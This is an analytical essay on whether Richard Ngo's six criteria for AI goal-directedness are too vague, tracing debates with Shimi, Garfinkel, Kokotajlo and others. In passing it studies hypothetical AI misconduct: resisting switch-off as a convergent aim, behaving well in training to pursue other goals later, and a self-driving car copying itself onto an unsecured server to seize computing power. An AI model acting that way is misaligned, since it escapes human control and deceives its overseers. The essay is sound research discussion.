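# Are Richard Ngo's six criteria for goal-directedness too vague to use?

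## What the six criteria say and what they were written for

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing goals of one's own. People have it, a pocket calculator does not, and researchers in AI safety disagree about how much of it future AI systems will have. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind who went on to work at OpenAI, broke the property down into six traits: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that performs about as well as humans, or better, across a wide range of tasks. Ngo also calls goal-directedness "agency".)

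Other researchers have since questioned the wording of the criteria. Calling a criterion "too vague" can mean at least two things, that it isn't crisp or that it isn't measurable. A criterion is crisp if it has a stated boundary, so we can tell whether a given system meets it. It is measurable if there is a procedure for giving a system a score that different observers can agree on. Ngo didn't promise that his criteria would be either. He wanted them for one step of an argument about why AGI might be dangerous, and it's hard to judge how exact they need to be without knowing what that step is.

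### The argument behind the list

In the introduction to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that intelligence is why humans, rather than other species, control the world. If people build much more intelligent AIs that don't want to obey them, he writes, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". He says this short version relies on several vague concepts, so he splits it into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. The six criteria are meant to clarify the second claim, about autonomous agents.

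Such an AI might value power for its own sake, or people might hand power to it, but Ngo focuses mainly on the possibility that it would seek power as a means to other goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that if the thesis holds, someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of what it will do. For example, an agent that wants to fetch coffee and one that wants to make paperclips would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to stay in operation.

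But the fact that an action would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't mean the agent will take it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three increasingly strong claims that writers on the subject tend to run together. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

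Ngo had included a similar condition in his own argument six years earlier. He argues that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous power-seeking only in systems whose final goals are large enough to benefit from things like extra resources, and which go after those things even when that leads to extreme outcomes. He doesn't think AGI will obviously be like this. Human history is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because nobody had to strategise over centuries for our species to take over the world. It was enough for many people to invent a slightly better tool or explore slightly further afield. Evolution also gave humans a direct taste for power, so it's hard to tell how much of our ambition comes from working out that power is useful. An AGI might have only small goals, care about following rules, or have no goals of its own.

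Ngo wanted to know which real systems are anything like the agents assumed in formal work on instrumental convergence, and that work does not settle the question. Tarsney proves that power is a convergent aim in a certain sense, but the proof starts with an agent that already has a utility function (a function that scores each outcome, with higher scores for preferred outcomes) and always picks the option with the highest expected score. Even for such an agent, the prediction that it will seek power is often weak, because without knowing its final goals one cannot always tell which option gives it more power. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

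### Whose goal is it?

Ngo separates a system's own goals from its "design objectives", which are what its designers built it to do well at or what evolution selected it for. Insects maintain complex societies by instinct, without understanding what those societies are for. Ngo thinks the same is probably true of the game-playing AIs of his day, such as DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, which could win without understanding what winning is or how its moves led to it. An AI that traded very well on the stock market could likewise gain a lot of power without ever having power as a goal.

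Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had drawn nearly the same distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using the example of a bottle cap. A designer chose the cap's shape to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for ways to do so. They also describe a system trained in mazes and rewarded for reaching doors, all of which happen to be red. The system might learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and its behaviour in training would look the same. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, its behaviour would depend on which goal it had learned.

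### What Ngo found missing in earlier accounts

Utility functions are the most mathematical way to say what a system wants. Ngo's complaint is that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the framework tells us nothing about what to expect from a powerful AGI. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any system and write down its policy, the rule that fixes which action *a* it takes after each history *h* of events. Then define:

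U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step and any other behaviour would score less, so it maximises U perfectly. This construction also works for a robot that only twitches and for the bottle cap, whose "objective", as Hubinger and colleagues point out, is to behave like a bottle cap.

In an earlier post, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo considered whether restricting what counts as an outcome could save the framework. A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to get back to San Francisco. If utility is assigned to snapshots of the world, the traveller has spent $150 to end up at the start and looks irrational, although strictly speaking nobody returns to exactly the same state. If utility is assigned to whole histories,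 the traveller may just like going round in circles, and no behaviour counts as irrational. Using snapshots therefore lets the theory count some behaviour as irrational, but it also rules out sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single snapshot shows whether they managed it. Ngo recommended dropping formal coherence in favour of Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which he described as "more upfront about being inherently subjective", so he knew from the start that he was giving up some precision. He later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used, though he stood by the general argument.

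The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach, the intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. He applies it to people and chess computers, and even to clams and thermostats. To use the method, we have to attribute desires to the system, and Dennett's rule is to attribute the ones it ought to have, given its purpose and its place in the world. For people, there is a familiar list that includes survival, food and comfort, but nobody has such a list for a neural network with a trillion parameters. Ngo objects that the stance works only for someone who already knows which goals are likely, and that we wanted a theory of goal-directedness in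 order to find out whether intuitions about human goals carry over to AI at all. He does keep Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent is a modelling choice that makes sense at some levels of description and not at others.

Utility functions and the intentional stance both give behavioural definitions, which look only at what a system does. Ngo's deeper worry is that a system can try to do something and be bad at it. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying hard to win, but their moves might fit "wants to lose" about as well. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward, but sets aside the harder cases of irrationality. Ngo quite strongly prefers cognitive definitions, which look at the processes inside a system that produce its behaviour. In the comments on *AGI safety from first principles*, he said of definitions of intelligence that even if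 a behavioural and a cognitive one ranked all possible agents the same, the cognitive one would be much more valuable for thinking about AGI. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is about much the same contrast, between "behavioral and mechanistic approaches".

Hubinger and colleagues offer a cognitive definition. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system", and a mesa-optimiser is a trained model that does this. The bottle cap no longer qualifies, and Ngo calls the definition a promising start. But he questions what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. If it represents little, humans might fail the test, even though they are the best example of goal-directedness we have. He also complains that the definition puts human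 planners in the same class as gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which improves a network by small local adjustments and has no plans. Hubinger and colleagues say that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### The six traits

Ngo instead describes more specifically what kinds of thinking a goal-directed system does. He briefly defines each trait, then describes what lacking it might look like.

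1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An AGI that learned from abstract, third-person data might have a highly sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the AGI itself. Ngo suggests that an advanced language model or physics model could be like this.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system might fall short here if it only ever considers plans of the form "solve this subproblem, then the next one".
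3. Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of the outcomes they produce. In moral philosophy the word names a theory of right and wrong, but Ngo means only that the system's preferences about actions depend mainly on what the actions lead to. Humans are far from fully consequentialist, since people often stick to a rule whatever the pay-off.
4. Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods. A system that cares only about small-scale events may ignore what its actions do in the long run. Training always takes place in small environments, so an AI would have to generalise from them to acquire a large-scale goal.
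5. Coherence: it is unified behind the single plan it judges best. (This isn't the formal coherence of the 2019 post.) Humans lack it when impulse and considered judgement pull in different directions, or when their goals change a lot over time. Ngo finds the trait most natural to think about in groups, whose members may agree and coordinate to a greater or lesser extent.
6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change. A system might lack this if one initial plan was usually good enough in the environment where it developed. Ngo mentions "sphexish" behaviour, after a digger wasp known for starting its routine over whenever an experimenter disturbs it. He also imagines many AIs drawing up a plan together and leaving its execution to one that can't rethink it very well.

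Ngo then briefly applies the criteria to some familiar systems. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers according to traffic, and it may have some of the other traits to a slight degree. A question-answering system could lack either planning or consequentialism and still do its job. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. AGI as traditionally pictured has all six traits, which would make it capable of seeking power as a means to its other goals.

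The six traits can make an AI capable of seeking power, but they don't determine whether it will. A highly goal-directed AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek power, and an AI whose final goal was power might seek it with few of the traits. So even an exact version of the list would not be a test for whether an AI is dangerous.

Ngo offers the list as a good starting point and the right type of way to analyse goal-directedness, not as precise or complete. Each trait is a spectrum, and a system can be high on some and low on others, so there are many ways to be less than fully goal-directed. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) likened the traits to sliders and asked how this picture fitted with Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AGI threatens human survival, expects capable AIs to shape the world coherently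 towards their goals. Ngo conceded much of Yudkowsky's view. He said that people want an AI to plan and to think creatively and flexibly, but also to keep its goals small and never reason about humans as means to an end, and that this exception becomes more and more unnatural as the AI gets more capable. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how tightly these abilities are linked in systems around or somewhat above human level. If they are tightly linked even at that level, scoring them separately is much less useful.

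In the same interview, Ngo was relaxed about working with the concept of general intelligence before anyone could define it properly, and he takes the same attitude to the six traits. He told Filan that the industrial revolution began before people had a precise concept of energy, and that one could hope for a more precise concept of intelligence to arrive in the same way.

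## What each criterion leaves open

Somebody who calls Ngo's criteria too vague might have any of four complaints in mind: the criteria may not be crisp, they may not be measurable, a word in a definition may be so unclear that two readers picture different traits, or there may be no rule for combining the six traits into one verdict. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others. For example, you can measure anyone's height with a tape measure and still not know where "tall" begins.

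Many of the detailed questions came in the comments under Ngo's 2020 post. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote a literature review on goal-directedness, went through several of the criteria there, and Ngo replied point by point. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher with a background in cognitive science, analyzed the post quotation by quotation in a separate commentary.

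### Self-awareness and planning

Under Ngo's self-awareness criterion, a system understands that it is part of the world. Ngo explains this trait using the idea of a first-person perspective, which Kralisch thought brings in many other assumptions. A robot has good reason to model its own body, since its body is present in every environment it works in, but it could do this without recognizing that it is modelling itself. It's unclear whether such a robot has the trait. A robot can also keep track of its arm without knowing that people can switch it off, and only a system that knows about the switch has a reason to guard it. Kralisch accepts that a language model or physics model might have no picture of itself. But if it learned by running experiments, it would encounter its own outputs and have to model itself at least a little.

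Planning, in Ngo's sense, means considering a wide range of action sequences, including long ones. A system can consider long sequences without considering a wide range. A Go program, for example, may look many moves ahead but consider only Go moves. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, discussed this case in his comments on a draft of the post, and Ngo published them in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. Garfinkel considers DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo only a little bit "agenty". It helps to think of AlphaGo as trying to win, but it has no goals beyond the end of the game and does nothing outside Go to improve its chances. Garfinkel would rate a system by how useful it is to explain its behaviour through goals, how far in the future those goals lie, and how far they lie outside the domain it acts in. He and Ngo agree that agency comes in degrees, but they divide it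 into different dimensions, and there is no obvious way to decide whose division is better.

Shimi doubted Ngo's examples of systems that lack planning. He thought a system with a restricted set of actions could still be goal-directed, and that the restriction would mainly make a deceptive plan harder to carry out. Ngo agreed that a lack of planning doesn't guarantee that a system isn't goal-directed, and called it one contributing factor. He said people also plan in a restricted way when they only do things they have seen others do, and that this makes them less goal-directed. He didn't say how much such restrictions reduce goal-directedness.

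### An optimiser with its objective left out

Shimi's most serious question was what happens when a system combines self-awareness, planning and consequentialism. Such a system models itself as part of the world, considers possible plans and chooses one by the value of its outcome, which sounds like an optimiser. Ngo had objected to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser because it requires an explicitly represented objective, but his own criteria also need something to assign values to outcomes.

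Ngo replied that his definition relies more on the system representing the values of its choices than on it representing an objective function. A chess player can see that one move is better than another without having a formula for good positions in their head. Ngo added that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. Shimi answered that "explicit representation" is at least odd enough that people can see it needs repair, while the same oddity is harder to see in Ngo's wording. Shimi conceded that the new wording might eventually lead someone to a better way of defining the objective. He seems right that the problem remains, because the criteria describe a system that ranks outcomes but don't explain where the ranking comes from.

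This is easy to answer for some systems. In comments on the draft, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn compared two small programs built on a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number. One mines bitcoin by trying inputs until the result falls below a threshold, and the other runs the function ten times and stops. Tallinn found it obvious that the miner is optimising something. One could also write a utility function for the other program, in which it "prefers" to stop after ten rounds, but it would be silly. Ngo agreed that the miner has an explicit utility function, but thought it pretty unlikely that AGIs would have one, since humans don't.

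Ngo writes that an agent can frame its goals in any concepts it has, including rules and facts about its own thinking. Shimi wondered if this amounted to a utility function over groups of situations that the agent's concepts don't distinguish. Ngo wasn't sure, and worried that talk of utility functions gives "an illusion of mathematical transparency". Shimi then suggested temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It can express "eventually reach one of these states", written F p, and "never reach that state", written G ¬q, which resembles a moral rule. Shimi noted that the formulas can't express that one state is better than another, and that they refer to states of the world, whereas the agent only has its own abstractions of them.

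The consequentialism criterion is unclear even when we know what the system values. Another commenter pointed out that people also act from habit, from instinct, by imitation, or because the action feels good. Someone replied by asking whether a system needs self-awareness and planning before it can be consequentialist. Ngo's example of the GPS navigator suggests that a system can be slightly consequentialist with little of either.

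Ngo cites human rule-following as evidence that humans aren't fully consequentialist. Kralisch disagrees, because a system might follow a rule in some domain after learning that the rule works better there than working out the consequences each time. Someone who always keeps promises for that reason looks like a consequentialist over a lifetime, even though they look like a rule-follower on any given day. The definition is based on what a person's preferences about actions mainly depend on, and that changes with the period one looks at.

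### How long is long-term?

Ngo defines scale as being "sensitive" to distant and long-term effects. Shimi thought this could mean that the system values long-term plans more, that it merely doesn't discount a plan for being long, or that it cares equally about near and far, like a person whose moral circle has expanded. Ngo meant something weaker than any of these, that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes lead to different choices now. This definition is clearer but very easy to meet. Shimi pointed out that it covers a system that favours the long term in a single case as well as one that focuses on it.

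Ngo conceded more when a commenter raised two well-known thought experiments, an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to settle the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) and a factory AI that turns the observable universe into paperclips. Neither AI's initial goal sounds large. Ngo replied that the examples don't explain what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Suppose people reward an AI for solving maths problems, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training. It might learn to want the problems solved by any means, or to want them solved by thinking about them. Ngo would call only the first goal large-scale.

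Ngo then conceded that "large-scale" was maybe a bad word, because it's partly about how the agent thinks about its goal. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten, to raise by 1% the chance that at least one arrives. They might decide against it to save money, or they might never think of it, because they want to get a coffee, which is a different aim from "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". He pictures large-scale goals as having a mental "ignore context" tag. On this account, a goal can be large-scale even if it concerns a single cup on a table.

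One participant in the thread suggested instead that both AIs in the maths example might have the same goal, and that the one that seizes the galaxy's resources just has more agency, with more self-awareness and more varied plans. If that's right, a high score for scale partly repeats the scores for other traits.

Shimi asked whether coherence requires a goal-directed system to keep one goal forever. He agreed that such a system would be very dangerous but doubted that it was the only kind. Ngo said the system needs to keep the goal "for more than a few minutes", with the whole system working towards it. Shimi accepted "long enough", which could mean anything between a few minutes and forever. Kralisch found coherence the hardest trait to judge and thought it would depend heavily on how people build the system.

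What we count as the system also matters. Ngo thinks a group of AIs with different skills could be much more agentic than any of its members. Kralisch imagines a fairly weak stock-trading AI that asks a superintelligent question-answering system how to make money. If we score the two separately, the trader looks incompetent and the question-answerer looks passive, and neither score measures what they can do together.

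Flexibility drew the least criticism. Shimi agreed with it completely and compared it to the distinction in psychology between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. Kralisch added that AGIs may think so much faster than humans that they'd balance thinking and acting very differently. If so, how often people revise their plans is a poor guide to how often a flexible AGI should revise its own.

### Adding up the scores

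In his answer about coherence, Ngo said we should call a system goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the criteria, even if it isn't perfect on all of them. The two systems below and their scores, from 0 to 3, are invented to show how much this rule decides.

| | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
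| System B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

If "highly" means 2 or more, A qualifies on five of the six traits and B on four, so both are goal-directed. If it means 3, A qualifies on three and B on two, so neither is goal-directed, because three out of six isn't most.

Ngo's rule also gives no ranking. If the scores are simply added, A leads by 13 to 12, but if the scale criterion counts double, B leads by 15 to 13. Adding the scores also gives a rise from 0 to 1 the same weight as a rise from 2 to 3. Someone who thinks that having any of a trait matters most might instead award 0, 3, 4 and 5 points for the four levels, and then B leads by 24 to 23 even with the criteria weighted equally.

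Ngo discussed a similar problem with intelligence in his interview with Filan. He mentioned a parody paper which argues that size isn't a clear concept because height, weight and width are different things. It still makes sense to talk about machines that are bigger than humans, and we could likewise rank A and B without weights if A had matched or beaten B on every trait. The analogy helps less when comparing a tall, thin machine with a short, wide one.

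In his comments on the draft, Garfinkel pointed out that a single number describes human intelligence fairly well because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but AI systems may have very different profiles. Similarly, if the six traits rise and fall together, almost any sensible weighting of them gives about the same ranking. Ngo doubts that they are so tightly linked in systems around human level, which are the ones he most needs to rank.

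All this assumes that we already have the scores, but nobody in these discussions had a procedure for producing them. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, imagined replacing a system that searches through options with a gigantic table listing the output that system would give for each input. The table would behave identically without doing any searching. It would presumably score close to zero on Ngo's planning criterion, since the criteria are about how a system thinks. Ngo replied that such tables are too extreme to be a good guide, and that behaviour needs interpreting anyway. If a system stops pursuing its goal in a new environment, it may not be smart enough, or the testers may have chosen a bad environment.

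Gleave's broader complaint is harder to dismiss. He said that researchers have no good definition of an optimiser, let alone a way to recognise one from the inner workings of a complex system. He added that he could only infer that humans are optimising from their behaviour. Max Daniel, another commenter on the draft, mostly agreed, but concluded that people should work on the concept rather than rely on behaviour. In 2025, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* still raised the question of how to distinguish having a goal from having the possibility of achieving it.

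### Does the risk argument supply a rule?

The argument that Ngo wrote the criteria for covers only systems with large-scale goals, which may partly settle how to combine the scores. It seems to follow, though Ngo doesn't say so, that scale should be a requirement, not a score added to the others. System A scores 0 on scale, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to seek power, however well it plans. System B is the one to worry about, even though it came second on the plain total.

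B would still have to work out that power would help and then act on that, which takes some planning and some consequentialism. It would also need some self-awareness to protect itself from being switched off. The argument doesn't establish how much of each is enough.

A system outside the argument isn't necessarily safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, suspected that even bounded goals could lead to power-seeking, though he called his arguments shaky. In the comments on the draft, he imagined a very smart self-driving car that only wants to reach Reno quickly, obey the law and keep its passengers safe. At a traffic light, it wonders whether it is living in a simulation whose owner could shorten the road to one metre. It puts a copy of itself on an unsecured server so that the copy can take over a lot of computing power and try to make a deal with the owner.

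Tallinn objected that this goal still feels unbounded, since the car will pursue a tiny chance of improvement where a bounded system would decide the odds were too low to bother. Kokotajlo answered that the odds might not be so tiny by the standards of car makers, who already work to reduce the chance of an accident by tiny fractions of a percent. He added that the gain would be huge, since the trip would take one second instead of several hours.

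Ngo's coffee drinker would never have had the car's idea. If a large-scale goal is one with an "ignore context" tag, the car has a large-scale goal even though Reno is only a few hours away, so it isn't a counterexample to the entry condition. But if "large-scale" comes to mean "pursued by extreme means if necessary", it's close to true by definition that only systems with large-scale goals go to extremes. The condition would then not help predict which systems will, unless somebody can spot the tag before the system acts on it.

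## What the 2021 literature review objected to, and Ngo's reply

Shimi's questions in 2020 were mostly about the wording of particular criteria. In 2021 he, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review that compared Ngo's whole list with other writing about goals in psychology, philosophy and AI safety. Their main complaint about the list wasn't vagueness.

The reviewers wanted a benchmark for definitions of goal-directedness. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, had suggested that intuitions do for philosophy what experimental data do for science, so a definition should agree with them in simple and obvious cases. The reviewers collected the intuitions that recurred in their reading and turned them into five tests. They didn't necessarily share these intuitions. When Shah summarised the tests as properties a goal-directed system should have, Shimi, one of the reviewers,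 asked for a correction because the three had only extracted them from other people's work.

### Five tests

If every utility function counts as a goal, then everything has goals, including Shah's twitching robot. The reviewers therefore asked for a restricted space of goals, or for goals that aren't utility functions. In Ngo's account, goals are made of the system's own concepts, which the reviewers thought pointed towards a concrete space of goals. But they found this account hard to evaluate because nobody understood well what concepts such systems form. This is the closest they came to calling Ngo's proposal vague, and it concerns his account of what goals are, not any of the six criteria.

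To pass the review's explainability test, an account of goal-directedness should provide a way to explain a system by its goals. The more goal-directed the system is, the more this explanation should improve on a purely mechanical one. For example, if you suppose that AlphaGo wants to win, you can predict how the game will probably end, though not AlphaGo's next move. Ngo's list passed because planning and consequentialism "boil down to internal search", so one can predict the system from its mechanism as well as from its goals. Shimi had raised the same internal-search reading in 2020 as a difficulty for Ngo, since it makes a goal-directed system sound like an optimiser.

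The generalisation test is whether more goal-directed systems adapt better when their environment changes. The reviewers found nobody who denied that they do, at least for reasonably competent systems, and Ngo's flexibility criterion covers this in almost the same words. His scale criterion covers far-sightedness, the idea that more goal-directed systems have longer-term goals. Only AI safety researchers cared much about far-sightedness. For Dennett or a neuroscientist, a system that looks only a short way ahead can still be goal-directed.

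The last test, on competence, separates how close a system can get to its goal from how efficiently it gets there. A bad chess player may want to win as much as a good one, so the reviewers required only a minimum of ability, but they expected efficiency to rise with goal-directedness. Ngo's criteria don't require success, and the reviewers thought efficiency should follow from planning, consequentialism and flexibility. They mentioned a possible counterexample, Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top few percent of actions instead of always taking the best. It might still reach its goal, but less efficiently.

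Ngo's criteria do well on these tests, but criteria tend to do well on tests partly drawn from them. The reviewers cited his scale criterion as evidence that people associate goals with far-sightedness, and his flexibility criterion as evidence that they associate goals with generalisation.

### Emergence and prediction

The 2021 literature review's one real objection was that Ngo's definition focuses on "how goal-directedness emerges, instead of what it entails" for a system. The definition is therefore less helpful for prediction than Dennett's intentional stance, which provides a method for predicting a system's behavior from its supposed goals. There is no comparable method for predicting what a system will do from its high score on planning and low score on scale.

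This is a slightly odd description of the list, because none of the six definitions mentions training. It fits the surrounding chapter better, where Ngo argues that agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop and that don't come automatically with intelligence. He could imagine language models answering questions that no human can answer while having none of the six traits. But he expected AIs that train in competition with each other to become good at changing their plans, and to consider more plans over longer periods than their rivals.

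The objection also seems hard to reconcile with the criteria passing the explainability test, since that test was about predictive power. Perhaps the reviewers meant that we can use the criteria to tell that a system is searching for something, which helps a bit with prediction, but not what it's searching for.

The reviewers were surprised that Ngo included self-awareness. No other source they had read made it a condition of goal-directedness, though it comes up more often in discussions of agency, and Ngo uses "agency" and "goal-directedness" to mean the same thing. They said the question needed more research, without saying Ngo was wrong, and left self-awareness out of their tests.

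The reviewers did complain about missing formalisation, but in the intentional stance, which counts a system as goal-directed if we explain it better by its goals. They objected that this doesn't specify whether "better" means more accurately, with less computation, or both, or how many wrong predictions are too many. They thought this mattered because people readily see minds in things. ELIZA, an early chatbot, only picked out keywords and rephrased what its users typed, yet some users became emotionally attached to it.

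In their conclusion, the reviewers named two other proposals as the most promising: a version of the intentional stance that uses utility functions, and a fully formal definition by Kosoy. So they probably preferred more exact definitions to Ngo's, even though they didn't fault him for being inexact. They also noted that nobody had settled how to state the requirement that a utility function be simple, which the first proposal depends on.

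### Ngo's three reasons

Ngo answered in the comments. Some definitions, he wrote, help us predict agents that nobody has observed yet from the way people trained them. Others help us predict what an existing system will do next from what it has done so far. He thought the first kind mattered more at the time, for three reasons:

1. There are no AGIs to study, so anyone who asks how likely they are to be goal-directed has to ask how the trait would arise.
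2. An AI might behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later, so observed behaviour isn't enough.
3. If people build a system that is goal-directed in a dangerous way, they'll need to know what caused it before they can change the training.

Shimi agreed with Ngo's third point. On the first, he said that a definition should let us predict broadly what an AGI will do from how goal-directed it is, whereas we can learn from its training only which levels of goal-directedness are possible or likely. On deception, he said he had always wanted a definition that researchers could check by examining a system's inner workings as well as its behaviour, which might let them avoid deception during training. Ngo accepted that he had overlooked this option. He added that the intentional stance does not use it, so his point still held against the definition that the review had compared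 with his own.

That left a disagreement about the order of work. Shimi wanted to define goal-directedness first and then study how training produces it. On this view, researchers can't find out which training methods produce goal-directed systems until they can recognise one. Ngo would do both together, starting with a tentative definition, looking for examples and counterexamples among systems that people could build, and adjusting the definition as he went. This seems workable so long as the rough definition picks out some clear cases. Ngo said the remaining disagreement didn't seem particularly important.

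This disagreement reflected an older one. Shimi had argued in an earlier post that two systems that behave identically in every possible situation must be equally goal-directed. He reasoned that we care about goal-directedness because it affects safety and usefulness, which depend only on behaviour. Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they'll throw a punch, but people can be angry without hitting anyone, and they can pretend to be angry. He expected a purely behavioural definition of anger to miss much of what anger is. Shimi replied that if the pretender and the angry person would act the same in all circumstances, the difference doesn't matter to someone worried about getting punched.

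Ngo's better example was AlphaGo. The full program searches through many possible games before it moves. Without the search, its value network (the part that evaluates positions) still plays Go very well. It would be difficult to tell the two apart by watching them play, but knowing which one searches is very useful for predicting what they'll do in unfamiliar positions. The example also weakens the reviewers' objection, because Ngo's planning criterion is about the kind of fact that helps here, whether a system searches. Knowing this helps with prediction partly because we already know that both programs are built to win at Go.

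### What is the definition for?

Kokotajlo disliked the idea of testing definitions against the literature. He wanted a definition on which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If none exists, he would welcome that, because it would mean the arguments are wrong. Shah also said he would choose whichever definition makes the risk argument work best. He doubted that a definition based on explaining behaviour could tell us much about risk, though he said the five tests might still help guide research.

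Shimi thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition makes the arguments work. In a follow-up post, he explained why he had given up on starting from the arguments. He had looked at a well-known paper in which Stephen Omohundro argues that AIs with goals will tend to improve themselves and try to be rational. As far as Shimi could tell, each argument relied on only one property of such systems, that they try to get better at achieving their goals. But he was trying to define that property, so he was back to the intuitions he had started with.

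Ngo replied that it was "bad philosophy" to look for a fundamental property here. There's no formal definition of a table or of democracy, and he didn't expect one of agency. He would treat a complex concept as a "nebulous cluster of traits", decide which traits are worth including, study how they affect one another, and then break each trait down in the same way. Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering. His own approach starts from the danger and has four steps:

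1. People could build AGIs that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves something like agency.
2. Broadly speaking, these AGIs would have some kinds of thinking in common, such as making long-term plans and pursuing convergent instrumental goals.
3. By studying that thinking, researchers can identify traits that contribute a lot to the danger but little to the AI's capabilities.
4. They can then try to design training that prevents some of those traits from arising.

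Shimi accepted much of this and dropped his sharp distinction between starting from intuitions and starting from arguments. He objected that researchers were still on step 3 and didn't understand the traits well enough for step 4. He still thought goal-directedness probably had a core concept, close to the human kind, which researchers should find first and then adapt to AI safety. His model was the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who formalises a core idea of causation and then adjusts it to suit each problem.

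Kokotajlo still worried that testing definitions against intuitions might mean rejecting one that works perfectly well for the risk arguments. Shimi said he would happily accept such a definition, so they more or less agreed by the end.

I think step 3 is shakier than this exchange suggests.

The idea of training away dangerous traits assumes that some traits add much to the danger and little to capability, and planning and flexibility clearly aren't like that. Scale looks like the best candidate, since an AI that runs one factory has little need to care about the next century. But Ngo wrote in 2020 that an AI doing a chief executive's job would need to choose actions by their worldwide consequences over years or decades, so developers who want AIs for such jobs can't simply train that trait away.

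### Does the cluster defence answer the complaints?

The comparison with democracy deals well with the complaint that the criteria aren't crisp. People talk sensibly about democracy without a stated boundary, and they can do the same with agency. But nearly everyone agrees that plenty of countries are democracies and that plenty aren't, so we can argue about the rest by comparing them with these clear cases. Ngo had no AGIs to use in this way, which limits the comparison.

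Ngo's reply doesn't make the criteria measurable. A cluster concept such as democracy can be scored, but somebody first has to choose indicators that different observers can check. Ngo's four steps don't include this, although step 4 requires it, because developers can't tell whether new training has prevented a trait unless they can detect the trait. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is more pessimistic and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

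Ngo responds to the complaint about unclear words by saying we should analyse each trait in the same way as goal-directedness itself. That is the right response to someone who can't tell what "large-scale" means, but he had done only a little of that work, mostly when commenters pressed him.

On this view, the lack of a rule for combining the traits matters less, because someone who wants to prevent a particular dangerous trait doesn't need a total score. A total matters more for Ngo's other question, how likely AGIs are to be goal-directed. Even there, Shimi hoped only for a partial order, in which some systems rank above others and some pairs have no ranking.

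### Shorter lists

Later arguments about AI risk relied on fewer traits. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith focused on systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents reasonably accurately what the system would gain from having power over people. Strategic awareness is narrower than Ngo's self-awareness and closer to what the risk argument requires, since a robot that only keeps track of its own arm doesn't have it.

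Ngo also shortened his own list. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022, still being revised in 2025) describes an AI as "planning towards internally-represented goals" if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they'll lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This definition combines planning and consequentialism, and the word "consistently" partly covers coherence. Scale becomes a separate question about how broadly the goals generalise.

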